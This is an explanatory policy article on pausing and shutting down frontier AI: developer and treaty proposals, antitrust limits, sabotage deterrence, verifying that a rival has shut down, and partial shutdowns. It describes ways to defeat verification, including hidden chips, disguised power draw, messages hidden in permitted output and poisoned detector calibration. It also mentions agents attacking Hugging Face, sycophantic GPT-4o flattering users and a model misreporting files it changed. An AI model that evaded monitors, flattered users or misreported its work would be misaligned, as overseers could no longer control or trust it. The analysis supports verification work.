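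In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each developer would give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would "do the same," according to The Indian Express article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

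This resembles the exchange of 1991, in that a fairly easy first step got a quick answer. Altman did not commit OpenAI to the other two steps. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither his reply nor Elon Musk's "Dario is right" endorsed the whole plan. The companies haven't fully carried out the first step either. thezvi finds that both let evaluators in but gave them less access than an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down*, Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but suggested that companies could instead keep new capabilities away from the public. That would protect people from misuse of a new model but not from a model that escapes during testing.

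On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would apply only to frontier developers. Under it, an authority could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, or that passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he proposed no values for those thresholds.

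Amodei's most specific idea is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to build its successors. Safety work would be exempt, and a regulator could extend the wait. If a developer finished such a model every four months, the proposed law would let it use each one for capability research for only 30 to 60 of the roughly 120 days before the next arrived. The 14-day rule that Anthropic is testing on itself would allow about 106 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* also notes that Anthropic's own wait is much shorter. It is shorter because a developer that waits alone loses ground to its rivals.

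OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. It called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. To pass the first, a developer would have to show that it can monitor its model's behaviour. OpenAI would measure capability partly by *perplexity*, which Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes as a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI has begun publishing its perplexity figures, although rivals could learn something from them.

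A shared number would help, because a threshold promise needs a condition that everyone can check. But perplexity alone may be a poor choice, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while its model became more dangerous. OpenAI does say other tests should accompany perplexity. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the thresholds or any penalty for ignoring them.

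Governments have promised less than the companies. After Trump met Xi in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," which Beijing called an AI dialogue. The two governments agreed to talk, but neither accepted a limit on its systems. The reporting channel could still prevent one side from mistaking an AI accident for an attack.

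The most demanding text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of outside estimates for GPT-4. Members would keep AI chips in monitored facilities and ban research that brought superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing AI systems that members considered safe. Members could also act against a dangerous project in a country that had never joined, which is how the draft deals with the outsider in the five-lab example. The researchers accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

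| Proposal | Trigger | Members | Penalty for breach | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* petition | Left open | States in a future framework | None named | Development |
| Amodei, September | Evaluators at once, limits once developers agree | Frontier developers, then governments | None named | Mainly development |
| Altman's matching pledge | Anthropic's own pledge | OpenAI | None named | Evaluators' access, with no stop |
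| Amodei, November | A much more capable model, or a threshold passed without safeguards | Frontier developers under US law | Regulator blocks training, internal use or release | Development and new releases |
| OpenAI, November | A capability threshold | All frontier developers | None named | Development |
| US–China dialogue | A serious incident, for the reporting channel | Two governments | None | Communication, with no stop |
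| MIRI draft | Training above the limit, or banned research | The United States, China and states that join | Sanctions, rising to action that disables the project | Development |

None of these promises would oblige rivals to switch off deployed systems together. Amodei came closest in June, when he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should have a model's release "blocked or reversed" if the model fails high safety standards, as it can ground an unsafe aircraft. Even that would stop one developer's model and leave its rivals' models on sale.

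### Why an agreement to stop may be illegal

The five-lab contract may violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by weighing their benefits against their harms, a test called the *rule of reason*. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, so companies can't defend them by pointing to good effects. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause is in form an agreement to stop making or selling something. A joint shutdown would look even worse, because it would take products away from paying customers.

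Felstead shows that the antitrust risk of *Coordinated Pausing*, the scheme in which one developer's failed test leads others to pause related work, depends on the version adopted. If each developer decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement to prosecute, but also no assurance that anyone will stop. A formal contract risks per se illegality. A middle version, in which each developer signs separately with the same auditor, is easier to defend, though one firm's failed test would still restrict another firm's output. Features such as a duty to notify rivals and consequences for leaving make a pause trustworthy, but they are also the evidence a prosecutor would need.

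Safety may not be an adequate defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, because the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is good. A court might rule differently on catastrophic risks to people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who can sue even if federal officials approve.

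Several legal changes could help. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests the following:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees joint research the rule of reason and limits damages. The Act now excludes agreements to restrict output, so it would need an exception for temporary, reviewable pauses tied to a specific danger.
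- Congress could copy its 2015 exemption for companies that share information about cyber threats. This would let developers warn one another about a dangerous capability, but an exemption for sharing information would not by itself cover a joint stop.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on collaboration that they withdrew in December 2024. They have since opened an inquiry into doing so.
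- Developers could ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan before they carry it out.

A law that required every developer to stop at a given threshold would avoid most of the problem, because developers who stop to obey a law aren't conspiring with each other. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely one in the near term.

On the podcast *Invest Like the Best*, Altman said the hard part was finding a way to slow down that neither shut competitors out of the market nor looked like collusion. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that by September he was arguing that developers need not wait for an exemption "to begin the work." The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as writing that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government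 support." They are probably both right, because any company can admit an auditor by itself, while a shared limit on the pace of progress requires an agreement.

### Threatening sabotage instead

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI), relies on threats between states. A state that seemed close to dominating the world through AI would frighten its rivals, who could spy on its project, corrupt its training runs, attack its power supply or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres. No state would try to dominate because each would expect this response. The three call the result *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, and think it already describes the position of the major powers. They want states to make it more stable by announcing which projects they would attack and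 by building data centres away from cities.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a threat of sabotage makes running alone less attractive. If a firm or state scores 5 by running alone and −20 if a rival wrecks its project, it does better to stop once it puts the chance of sabotage above one in five. The threat requires neither trust nor an antitrust exemption, and it also applies to those who never signed an agreement.

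Critics doubt that states could carry out the threat at the right moment. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND contrast it with nuclear deterrence, in which a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM a state has to strike first, on uncertain evidence about progress inside a laboratory. It may start a war over a harmless project, or wait so long that the rival has already copied the model elsewhere. David Abecassis of MIRI argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that states would need to set their red lines well before superintelligence, at a point where they can observe a violation and still have time to respond.

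That revision moves the idea closer to a treaty, since states would have to agree on what counts as a violation and let others check for violations. Threats of sabotage also give every state a reason to hide and harden its data centres, which would make a promised stop harder to verify. The threat is aimed at bids for dominance, so it does not help a company that suspects a fault in an ordinary product.

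### Who might gain from an agreed stop

Opponents of a slowdown worry most about hostile states. Business Today's *'No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness'* reports that in September Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI, wins." An American law would not bind Chinese developers, and Amodei himself says they are rarely more than six to 12 months behind.

A short delay is easier to defend against this objection than a permanent slowdown. If the American lead is seven months, a single 90-day stop would cut it to about four. But if American developers slowed by a quarter indefinitely and Chinese developers did not, the lead would shrink by three months a year and disappear in a little over two years. The second calculation assumes that Chinese developers would keep their pace without newer American models to learn from, which is doubtful.

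Amodei proposes combining the slowdown with tighter controls on chip exports and on the copying of American models. thezvi agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and thinks its lead is larger than Amodei does. But these controls make a later agreement with China harder. In a passage Alberto quotes, the state-run newspaper Global Times called the September plan an attempt to preserve American hegemony and exclude China from governing AI. A government has little reason to join a pause if it expects its rival to use every month of it to pull further ahead.

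Amodei also rejects a full pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Common Dreams). One reason he gives is the danger that authoritarian states would get there first. thezvi wants him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. His answer would show whether he sees an assurance problem, which a treaty could solve, or simply prefers to continue.

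The second objection is that an agreed stop protects the companies already in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. He doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. A freeze does tend to keep the leaders ahead, since everyone stops where they are. Limiting the law to frontier developers spares small companies its costs only until they catch up and would start to threaten the leaders. Having a regulator set the thresholds, with independent auditors, would answer Karpf better than a private contract would. Amodei agrees that self-regulation is not enough, arguing that one company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone.

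A strong regulator could abuse its power to block training by using it against a company that had criticised the government, or by sparing one that had not. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, the start-up founder who called the November plan a gift to large developers, also complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026, which a federal judge found to be illegal retaliation, shows that the worry is reasonable.

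Amodei's June proposal addresses this by limiting the power to block a model to four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research), requiring an outside assessment first, and including protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A right to a quick appeal would also help, though a court that suspended an order while it heard the case could put a dangerous model back into service. An agreement that stopped every developer at once would be harder to use against one disfavoured company, but it would give officials power over the whole industry, so the rule for ending the stop would matter as much as the rule for starting it.

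## Verifying that a rival has switched its AI off

An agreement to stop together reassures a developer only if the developer can check that its rivals have stopped. Most proposals for checking focus on large training runs. A shutdown is harder to verify, because a model that the public can no longer use may still be running for its developer's engineers or for an intelligence agency.

A government that wants proof of a rival's shutdown may have to establish four things:

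- The public service has stopped.
- Nobody is using the model inside the company, the government or the armed forces.
- If the agreement sets a limit instead of a full stop, the speed or volume of use has fallen to that limit.
- Nobody has moved a copy of the model somewhere else.

Copies moved to another site are the hardest to rule out. A trained model is a file, and a trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. No instrument at a data centre can detect a copy that was removed before the inspectors arrived, so they have to look for hardware elsewhere that could run it.

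In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish checking the computing that an operator declares from searching for computing that it doesn't. They point out that a cheat will exploit whichever check is weakest. Even excellent inspections of declared sites therefore achieve little if nobody can find the undeclared ones.

### Why a running service is harder to check than a training run

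Training a frontier model occupies thousands of chips for months, but running it takes far fewer. The terabyte model above would fit in the memory of 13 Nvidia A100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, although so few chips would serve only a small number of users. An operator can also spread copies over many sites, because separate copies don't need to communicate.

Inference is also useful immediately. An operator training a model on 1,400 hidden A100s at 40% of their maximum speed would need about 66 days to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft treaty, and inspectors could catch it at any point in that time. An intelligence agency running a finished model on the same chips could get what it wanted in an afternoon.

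Forbidden inference looks much like permitted inference. If an agreement bans a developer's newest model but allows its older ones, the same chips do nearly the same kind of arithmetic whichever model they run.

### A hidden 2% of a 100 MW data centre

A data centre that uses 100 megawatts (MW) for computing would hold about 71,000 accelerator chips if each drew 1.4 kilowatts (kW), including its share of the surrounding equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses about 1 kW for each chip equivalent to Nvidia's H100, which would put the number at 100,000. If the operator claims to have stopped but keeps 2% of the site running, about 1,400 accelerators, by the first estimate, still draw 2 MW.

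How much work they could do depends on the model. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, uses the standard estimate of two operations per token for each parameter that the model activates. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore needs 200 billion operations per token. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but chips rarely get near their maximum when they generate text, because they spend much of the time waiting for data from memory. The table assumes two lower speeds and requests of 6,000 tokens, the average that Cankaya takes from OpenRouter's data:

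| Share of maximum speed | Tokens per second | Tokens per day | Requests per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 218,000 | 19 billion | 3.1 million |
| 30% | 655,000 | 57 billion | 9.4 million |

The hidden chips could handle 1% to 3% of OpenRouter's traffic, which Cankaya puts at about 2 trillion tokens a day. That is too little to replace a popular chatbot but plenty for a military cyber unit. If an AI agent reads and writes 50 tokens a second, the lower estimate is enough for about 4,400 agents working around the clock. The true capacity is probably higher, because the A100 dates from 2020 and a chip that draws 1.4 kW would be newer and faster.

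### From Shavit's proposal to the methods of 2026

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a way to check whether developers follow rules on large training runs. As Koopmanschap and Barten describe it, inspectors would track new AI chips from the factory to the data centre and rerun some of the training that developers declared. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's broader 2025 report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, also covers surprise inspections, tamper-proof cameras, satellites and whistleblowers. A MIRI catalogue from the same year lists up to a hundred measures.

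Baker and colleagues also cover large-scale deployment. They describe six layers that could each provide separate evidence: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They expect that operators could get around the technical layers until researchers solve many open problems. Their report covers only the use of thousands of chips over several months, so the hidden 1,400 would be near or below the minimum it considers.

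Nine methods bear on a shutdown:

| Method | What it sees | What defeats it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying public endpoints | Whether outsiders can use the model | Private use | Usable now |
| Power and heat measurement | Total consumption, and some changes in the type of work | Varying the energy that permitted work uses | Site meters exist, chip sensors are at the laboratory stage |
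| Satellite images | Large buildings and their cooling equipment | Small or disguised sites | Works above about 10 MW |
| Chip registers | Who owns chips and where they should be | Chips sold before the register began | Outside estimates only |
| Network monitoring | Data entering and leaving, or passing between chips | Messages hidden in permitted traffic | Designs and early research |
| On-site inspectors | Which machines are on | Other sites, or a restart after they leave | Familiar from arms control, but needs an agreement |
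| Signed hardware reports | What software a chip has loaded | Tampered or unregistered chips | Basic features are common, a trustworthy version is not |
| Recomputing logged work | Whether logged work ran as claimed | Work left out of the log | Works in tests on some Nvidia chips |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever staff know | Small, loyal teams | Could start now |

### What outsiders can see without permission

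Anyone can check whether a public AI service is off by trying to use it. When Anthropic cut off Claude Fable 5 in June, developers' requests returned an error within hours. But Baker and colleagues note that these checks miss private deployments, such as systems used for cyberattacks or a company's own research. An operator might also recognise an inspector's request by its wording or IP address, refuse it and keep serving everyone else.

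Satellites are good at finding large data centres, mainly because of the cooling equipment. A 10 MW site needs cooling towers or chiller plants that look unusually large for a building of about 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 MW in its test and missed all four below that size. At 1 MW, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket. If the operator moved the 1,400 hidden accelerators to their own building, the site would be well below the size that satellites can reliably detect. If the accelerators stayed where they were, satellite images would show only a large data centre that everybody already knew about.

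A chip register could narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think roughly a million would still be unaccounted for after further work, enough for about 700 clusters the size of the hidden one. New chips would be easier to track because one company, TSMC, makes nearly all of them. But tracking future sales wouldn't account for chips already in the wrong hands, and a register can't show what a chip is doing.

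### What a power meter can and cannot rule out

If a rival agrees to turn off everything at the 100 MW site, an electricity meter is a very good check. Consumption should fall almost to zero, so the 2 MW drawn by the hidden accelerators would be easy to notice. The check is much weaker if the site continues permitted work, because the operator can change how much energy that work uses.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much energy different operations use on A100 chips. The most energy-intensive operation they tested used about 25 times as much as the least. Even among 16-bit operations, energy use ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers the chip was multiplying. An operator can declare work that would normally use a lot of energy, run it on numbers that need less, and use the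 energy saved for hidden work.

Energy and time limit how much work a rival can hide on a chip. Let *h* be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work occupies. The saved energy, plus some uncertainty about idle power, leaves room for hidden work of at most 2.14*h* + 0.26, as a fraction of the chip's capacity. The hidden work must also fit into the remaining time, which limits it to 2(1 − *h*) because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The two limits meet when *h* is 0.42, so in the worst case a meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity.

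Real schedules may never reach that figure, because it assumes that every condition favours the cheat at once. But in a demonstration, cheating runs that used the same total energy as honest ones hid work equal to 19% to 41% of capacity. The limit falls to 5.9% under the conditions most favourable to the inspectors. They would have to rerun the declared work on their own chips, know how fast the operator's chips were running, and assume that the hidden work resembled one of two language-model workloads the researchers had measured. There is not yet a deployable way to observe the chips' speed. The paper gives no figure for a whole site, but if 5.9% applied to the 100 MW example, it would leave room for the work of about 4,200 accelerators, three times the number hidden.

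Sensors on individual chips can detect changes in the type of work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and fitted a detector to recordings of inference and idling to flag anything else. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, after a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter outside the chips can also detect synchronous training (many chips working in step) hidden within declared inference.

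These results are encouraging for verifying a pause in training but provide little evidence about verifying a shutdown. Kimpson's detector treats inference as normal, and he did not test whether it could tell a banned model from a permitted one. An operator could also sabotage the recordings used to set up the detector. When Kimpson added recordings of 18 short stretches of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, without replacing any, the detector completely missed one of the disguised training runs. It raised no extra alarms on declared work, so inspectors would have had no sign that it was broken.

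### Checking what the chips compute

Network monitoring can work because a useful AI service has to receive questions and send answers. Measuring the volume of traffic wouldn't help much, because text takes up so little data. At roughly four bytes per token, all the text for the hidden accelerators comes to about one megabyte a second in the lower estimate, which is tiny for a data centre.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a timestamped *hash* of everything that enters or leaves an AI cluster. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from the data, and it changes if the data changes. Inspectors could later ask the operator to show which declared work produced a given piece of traffic. An operator could still hide messages inside permitted answers, for example by choosing between equally plausible words according to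 a secret code. The method also would not reveal anything about a site where no taps had been installed to record traffic.

In a signed hardware report, a chip uses a secret key to sign a record of the software it has loaded. These reports could give inspectors a more detailed view than any other method, and some chips already have simple versions for ordinary computer security. But a Chinese inspector would have to trust reports from American-designed chips under the American operator's physical control, and Baker and colleagues say that insecure chips might need to be replaced.

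Researchers have made more progress on checking logged work by recomputing a sample of it. The same model can give slightly different results on different machines because chips round off numbers in different orders, so an operator who cheated could blame a mismatch on rounding. Cankaya, who works at MIRI, found that the differences are usually predictable. Inspectors can reproduce the result exactly if they know the chip type, the software, the model's parameters, how the operator divided the work between chips and how many requests each chip processed together. His software did this for parts of a small language model on four types of Nvidia chip.

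Inspectors need few samples to detect false entries in a log. If a fraction *p* of the log is false and they check *k* entries at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If one entry in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 gives a 96% chance. Cankaya thinks tens to hundreds of ordinary processors could do the checking, however large the data centre.

But an operator that hides 1,400 accelerators would leave their work out of the log, and every sample that inspectors recomputed would still pass. Recomputation can verify a shutdown only if inspectors can also show that the log covers every chip. Recomputation might reveal undeclared requests processed alongside declared ones, because the number of requests processed together can change the rounding. But in Cankaya's tests, the rounding sometimes stayed the same when that number changed, and the effect disappeared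 when the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens.

### Inspectors and whistleblowers

An inspector inside the building can check that machines are off much more easily than she can work out what a running machine is doing. MIRI's draft treaty relies on this by requiring operators to power off hardware at a monitored site when inspectors can't verify what it is doing. Inspectors then continuously confirm that it stays off. If 2% of the chips at the 100 MW site are still running, an inspector who checks 149 chips at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one that is running, provided the operator can't switch them off as she approaches.

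Nuclear arms control has used inspections of this kind for decades, and the obstacles to them are mainly political. When the chips are switched off, the operator also loses all the permitted work they could have done. A hospital using a harmless older model at the same site would lose access to it unless the operator could move that work elsewhere.

Whistleblowers may be the best hope of finding a secret site. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each of those people has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 99% when 100 people know and 40% when ten do. A few dozen people could probably run 1,400 accelerators, and a military unit would choose them for their discretion. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI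 Research*, Scher (2026) lists whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code among 28 possible ways to check limits on research, but cautions that some are not ready to use.

### Inspection against secrecy

The methods that provide the most evidence of a shutdown also expose the most confidential information. To recompute an answer, inspectors need the model's parameters and the user's prompt. The parameters may be a company's most valuable asset, and an intelligence agency's prompts could be state secrets. Even a power sensor can leak information. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which observers worked out a model's design from a chip's magnetic emissions.

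Registers and site inspections also create a military risk. If a government tells its rival where all its AI chips are, the rival can use that information to choose targets for bombing. This matters more if states threaten to sabotage one another's projects.

Baker and colleagues suggest analyzing the sensitive data on small computer clusters that both sides have secured. These clusters would report whether the operator complied without releasing the data. An operator can also use hashes to commit to a record now and later reveal only the parts that inspectors select. Nobody has yet built a system of this kind that two hostile states trust.

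Powering off hardware largely avoids the conflict between verification and secrecy, since an inspector learns little from a machine that isn't computing anything. A complete stop at known sites is therefore fairly easy to verify without exposing secrets, but it requires the operator to give up more than switching off only the most dangerous model would. Under that narrower agreement, inspectors would have to examine the computing that continues.

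### False alarms and missed cheating

A shutdown can also collapse because of mistakes in the checks. If the checks miss too much cheating, a developer that stops honestly must worry that its rival is still running its AI. If they raise too many false alarms, honest developers will face accusations, and each side may take an alarm as a reason to restart.

Sensors on a large site would produce many false alarms. If Kimpson's rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours held for every chip in the 100 MW example, inspectors would get about 8,000 an hour. That rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single alarm on a single chip, but even a rate a thousand times lower would mean about eight an hour. At the original rate, putting sensors on only 100 chips would produce about 11 false alarms an hour, but the operator could then move its hidden work to chips without sensors.

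A monthly inspection might catch cheating 80% of the time and wrongly accuse an honest operator 5% of the time. If the chance that a rival was cheating was 10% beforehand, a clean result would lower it to about 2%. An alarm would raise it only to 64%, so more than a third of alarms would be false. Over a year, an honest operator would have a 46% chance of at least one false accusation.

Combining two independent methods changes the balance:

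| Rule for declaring a violation | Cheating caught each month | False accusation each month | At least one false accusation in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One method raises an alarm | 80% | 5% | 46% |
| Either of two methods does | 96% | 9.75% | 71% |
| Both methods do | 64% | 0.25% | 3% |

Requiring both alarms looks better for a long shutdown, since an operator that cheats for three months would still have a 95% chance of being caught, but it is worse if a month of undetected use could decide a war or produce a lasting lead. A sensible agreement might let one alarm trigger a closer inspection and require both before anyone may restart.

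How accurate the checks must be also depends on which game the developers are in. In the earlier assurance game, each side needs only a better than one-in-three chance that the other will stop, so imperfect checks might be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, the checks have to catch enough cheating for the penalty to deter it.

### Anthropic's delay and the embedded evaluators

Anthropic's postponement of its next training run, originally planned for November 2026, shows how little outsiders can check a company's announcements. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training begins. The company's own documents are the only evidence for either. Its trial rule against using a new model for capability research for 14 days is also hard to check. Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research, and Amodei's essay doesn't mention anyone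 checking the 14 days or publishing a log of which jobs used the model.

Embedded evaluators could fill some of this gap. An evaluator with an employee's access could look at the schedule of jobs on the company's chips and ask engineers what they were working on. Pretraining uses so much hardware that it would be hard to hide from such an evaluator. The company could more easily hide internal use of a model it claimed to have switched off, but the evaluator could at least check access records and talk to the people who used to rely on the model.

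Outside reviewers have had real access so far, but thezvi found that it was less than an employee has. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and reported on 5 November that AI capability on well-specified tasks there was improving about twice as fast as before. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was studying the speed of progress and left before November, when training was originally due to start, so it couldn't have confirmed that training was delayed.

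Outside evaluators can help overcome secrecy more easily between companies in one country than between rival countries. Anthropic and OpenAI can each admit an organisation that both trust, without showing their models to each other. China's government would have little reason to trust an American evaluator's report on an American company, and the Pentagon would be very unlikely to admit a Chinese evaluator. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to jointly prepare verification measures. The two governments could start with a check that reveals few secrets, such as confirming that an agreed set of chips is switched off.

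## Partial shutdowns that cost less

A company that suspects a fault in an AI system can shut down part of it, for example by taking away a coding assistant's permission to delete files. This loses fewer customers to rivals than switching the whole system off, so a company may accept a partial shutdown where it would refuse a full one. How much a partial shutdown improves safety depends on where the danger comes from.

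### The options, from cheap to expensive

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early guide to these measures, describes five types: restricting users, limiting how often people can use a model, removing capabilities, prohibiting certain uses, and shutting the model down. A developer can combine them, for example by cutting off the public but keeping the service for hospitals. The paper warns that a shutdown is more likely than a narrower measure to break customers' products and send them to competitors. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before many customers depended on either. All five types require the developer to control access, so they are largely unenforceable for open-weight models.

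*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) later made these corrections one part of a broader safety system, supported by continuous monitoring and thresholds for acting. Companies have now tried most of the measures, though not always for safety reasons:

| Measure | Example | Risk it reduces | Risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one agent or customer | OpenAI's emergency procedure for its agents | Harm from activity that monitors flag | Anything the monitors miss |
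| Limit the rate of use | Bing's chatbot, 2023 | Harm that grows with the amount of use | Harm that takes only a few requests |
| Block one function | Claude Fable 5's cyber and biology limits | Misuse in those subjects | Disguised requests and faults elsewhere |
| Remove tools or internet access | ChatGPT's web browsing, 2023 | Direct action on outside systems | Bad advice and harmful code that people run themselves |
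| Return to an earlier model | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Faults that the update introduced | Faults that both versions share |
| Serve only vetted users | Claude Mythos 5 | Misuse by strangers | Stolen accounts and the model's own misbehaviour |

The order is rough. Losing its tools hardly affects a chatbot that answers history questions, but it makes a coding agent almost useless.

Stopping a single agent does not affect other customers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a Salesforce product that can halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account, and then block the credentials the agent needs. OpenAI changed its procedure after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and an AI monitor now alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. Staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this monitoring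 would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

These systems can stop a misbehaving agent only if the monitors flag it. Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times against 40 specially designed simulated attacks. It missed half of them every time and reliably caught only eight. Real attacks may be easier or harder to spot.

In February 2023, Microsoft limited its new Bing chatbot to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day, after it had become hostile or declared its love for users in long conversations. The company began relaxing the limits within days. It said that most people found their answer within five exchanges, so Microsoft gave up little by imposing the limit. But a rate limit would do much less to stop someone who needs a single answer about a pathogen.

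That July, OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's web browsing because the feature sometimes displayed content in ways that website owners had not agreed to. The rest of ChatGPT kept working, and browsing returned in September. OpenAI's pause of tool use in September 2026 dealt with a more serious danger, but it also made the models much less useful to its researchers.

### How Fable 5 hands over requests

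Fable 5's classifiers check each request and everything else the model reads, including files and search results. If they detect a request about offensive hacking, most kinds of biology or chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, an older model answers instead and the user sees a notice. At launch that model was always Opus 4.8. Anthropic later moved biology and chemistry requests to Opus 5, according to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

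Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no handover. Most customers therefore lost little, but a professional biologist lost most of what the new model offered. The company has since narrowed the restrictions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update on 7 August cut biology handovers by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable 5.1, released in September, also raises 60% fewer false alarms about cybersecurity. Part of that improvement comes from letting the model look for software vulnerabilities, but not write exploits for them. This helps defenders but gives up some protection, because an attacker also has to find a vulnerability before exploiting it.

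Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reports that Anthropic promised to show users the limit that had quietly weakened some of Fable 5's answers about building frontier models. Customers who know an answer has been weakened can check it or go elsewhere, but a hidden limit gives them reason to doubt every answer.

The handovers can't stop a request that gets past the classifiers, which was the government's concern when it suspended Fable 5 in June. They also do nothing about misbehaviour during ordinary work, such as a model misreporting which files it has changed.

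### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company was sure by Sunday that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder reported that free users got the old version first and paying users got it later on Tuesday.

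The rollback disrupted little because users kept a very similar model. OpenAI could be fairly confident that the rollback would work, since people had used the earlier version without the same complaints. Before the launch, it had less evidence of a problem. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but test users liked it and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. The company has since said it will let concerns like these block a launch, even when its measurements look good.

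### Vetted users and staged access

A developer can also release a model to a few trusted users first and admit more people as safeguards improve. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the first Mythos-class model only to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a public version followed in less than three months. Mythos 5 remained limited to vetted users.

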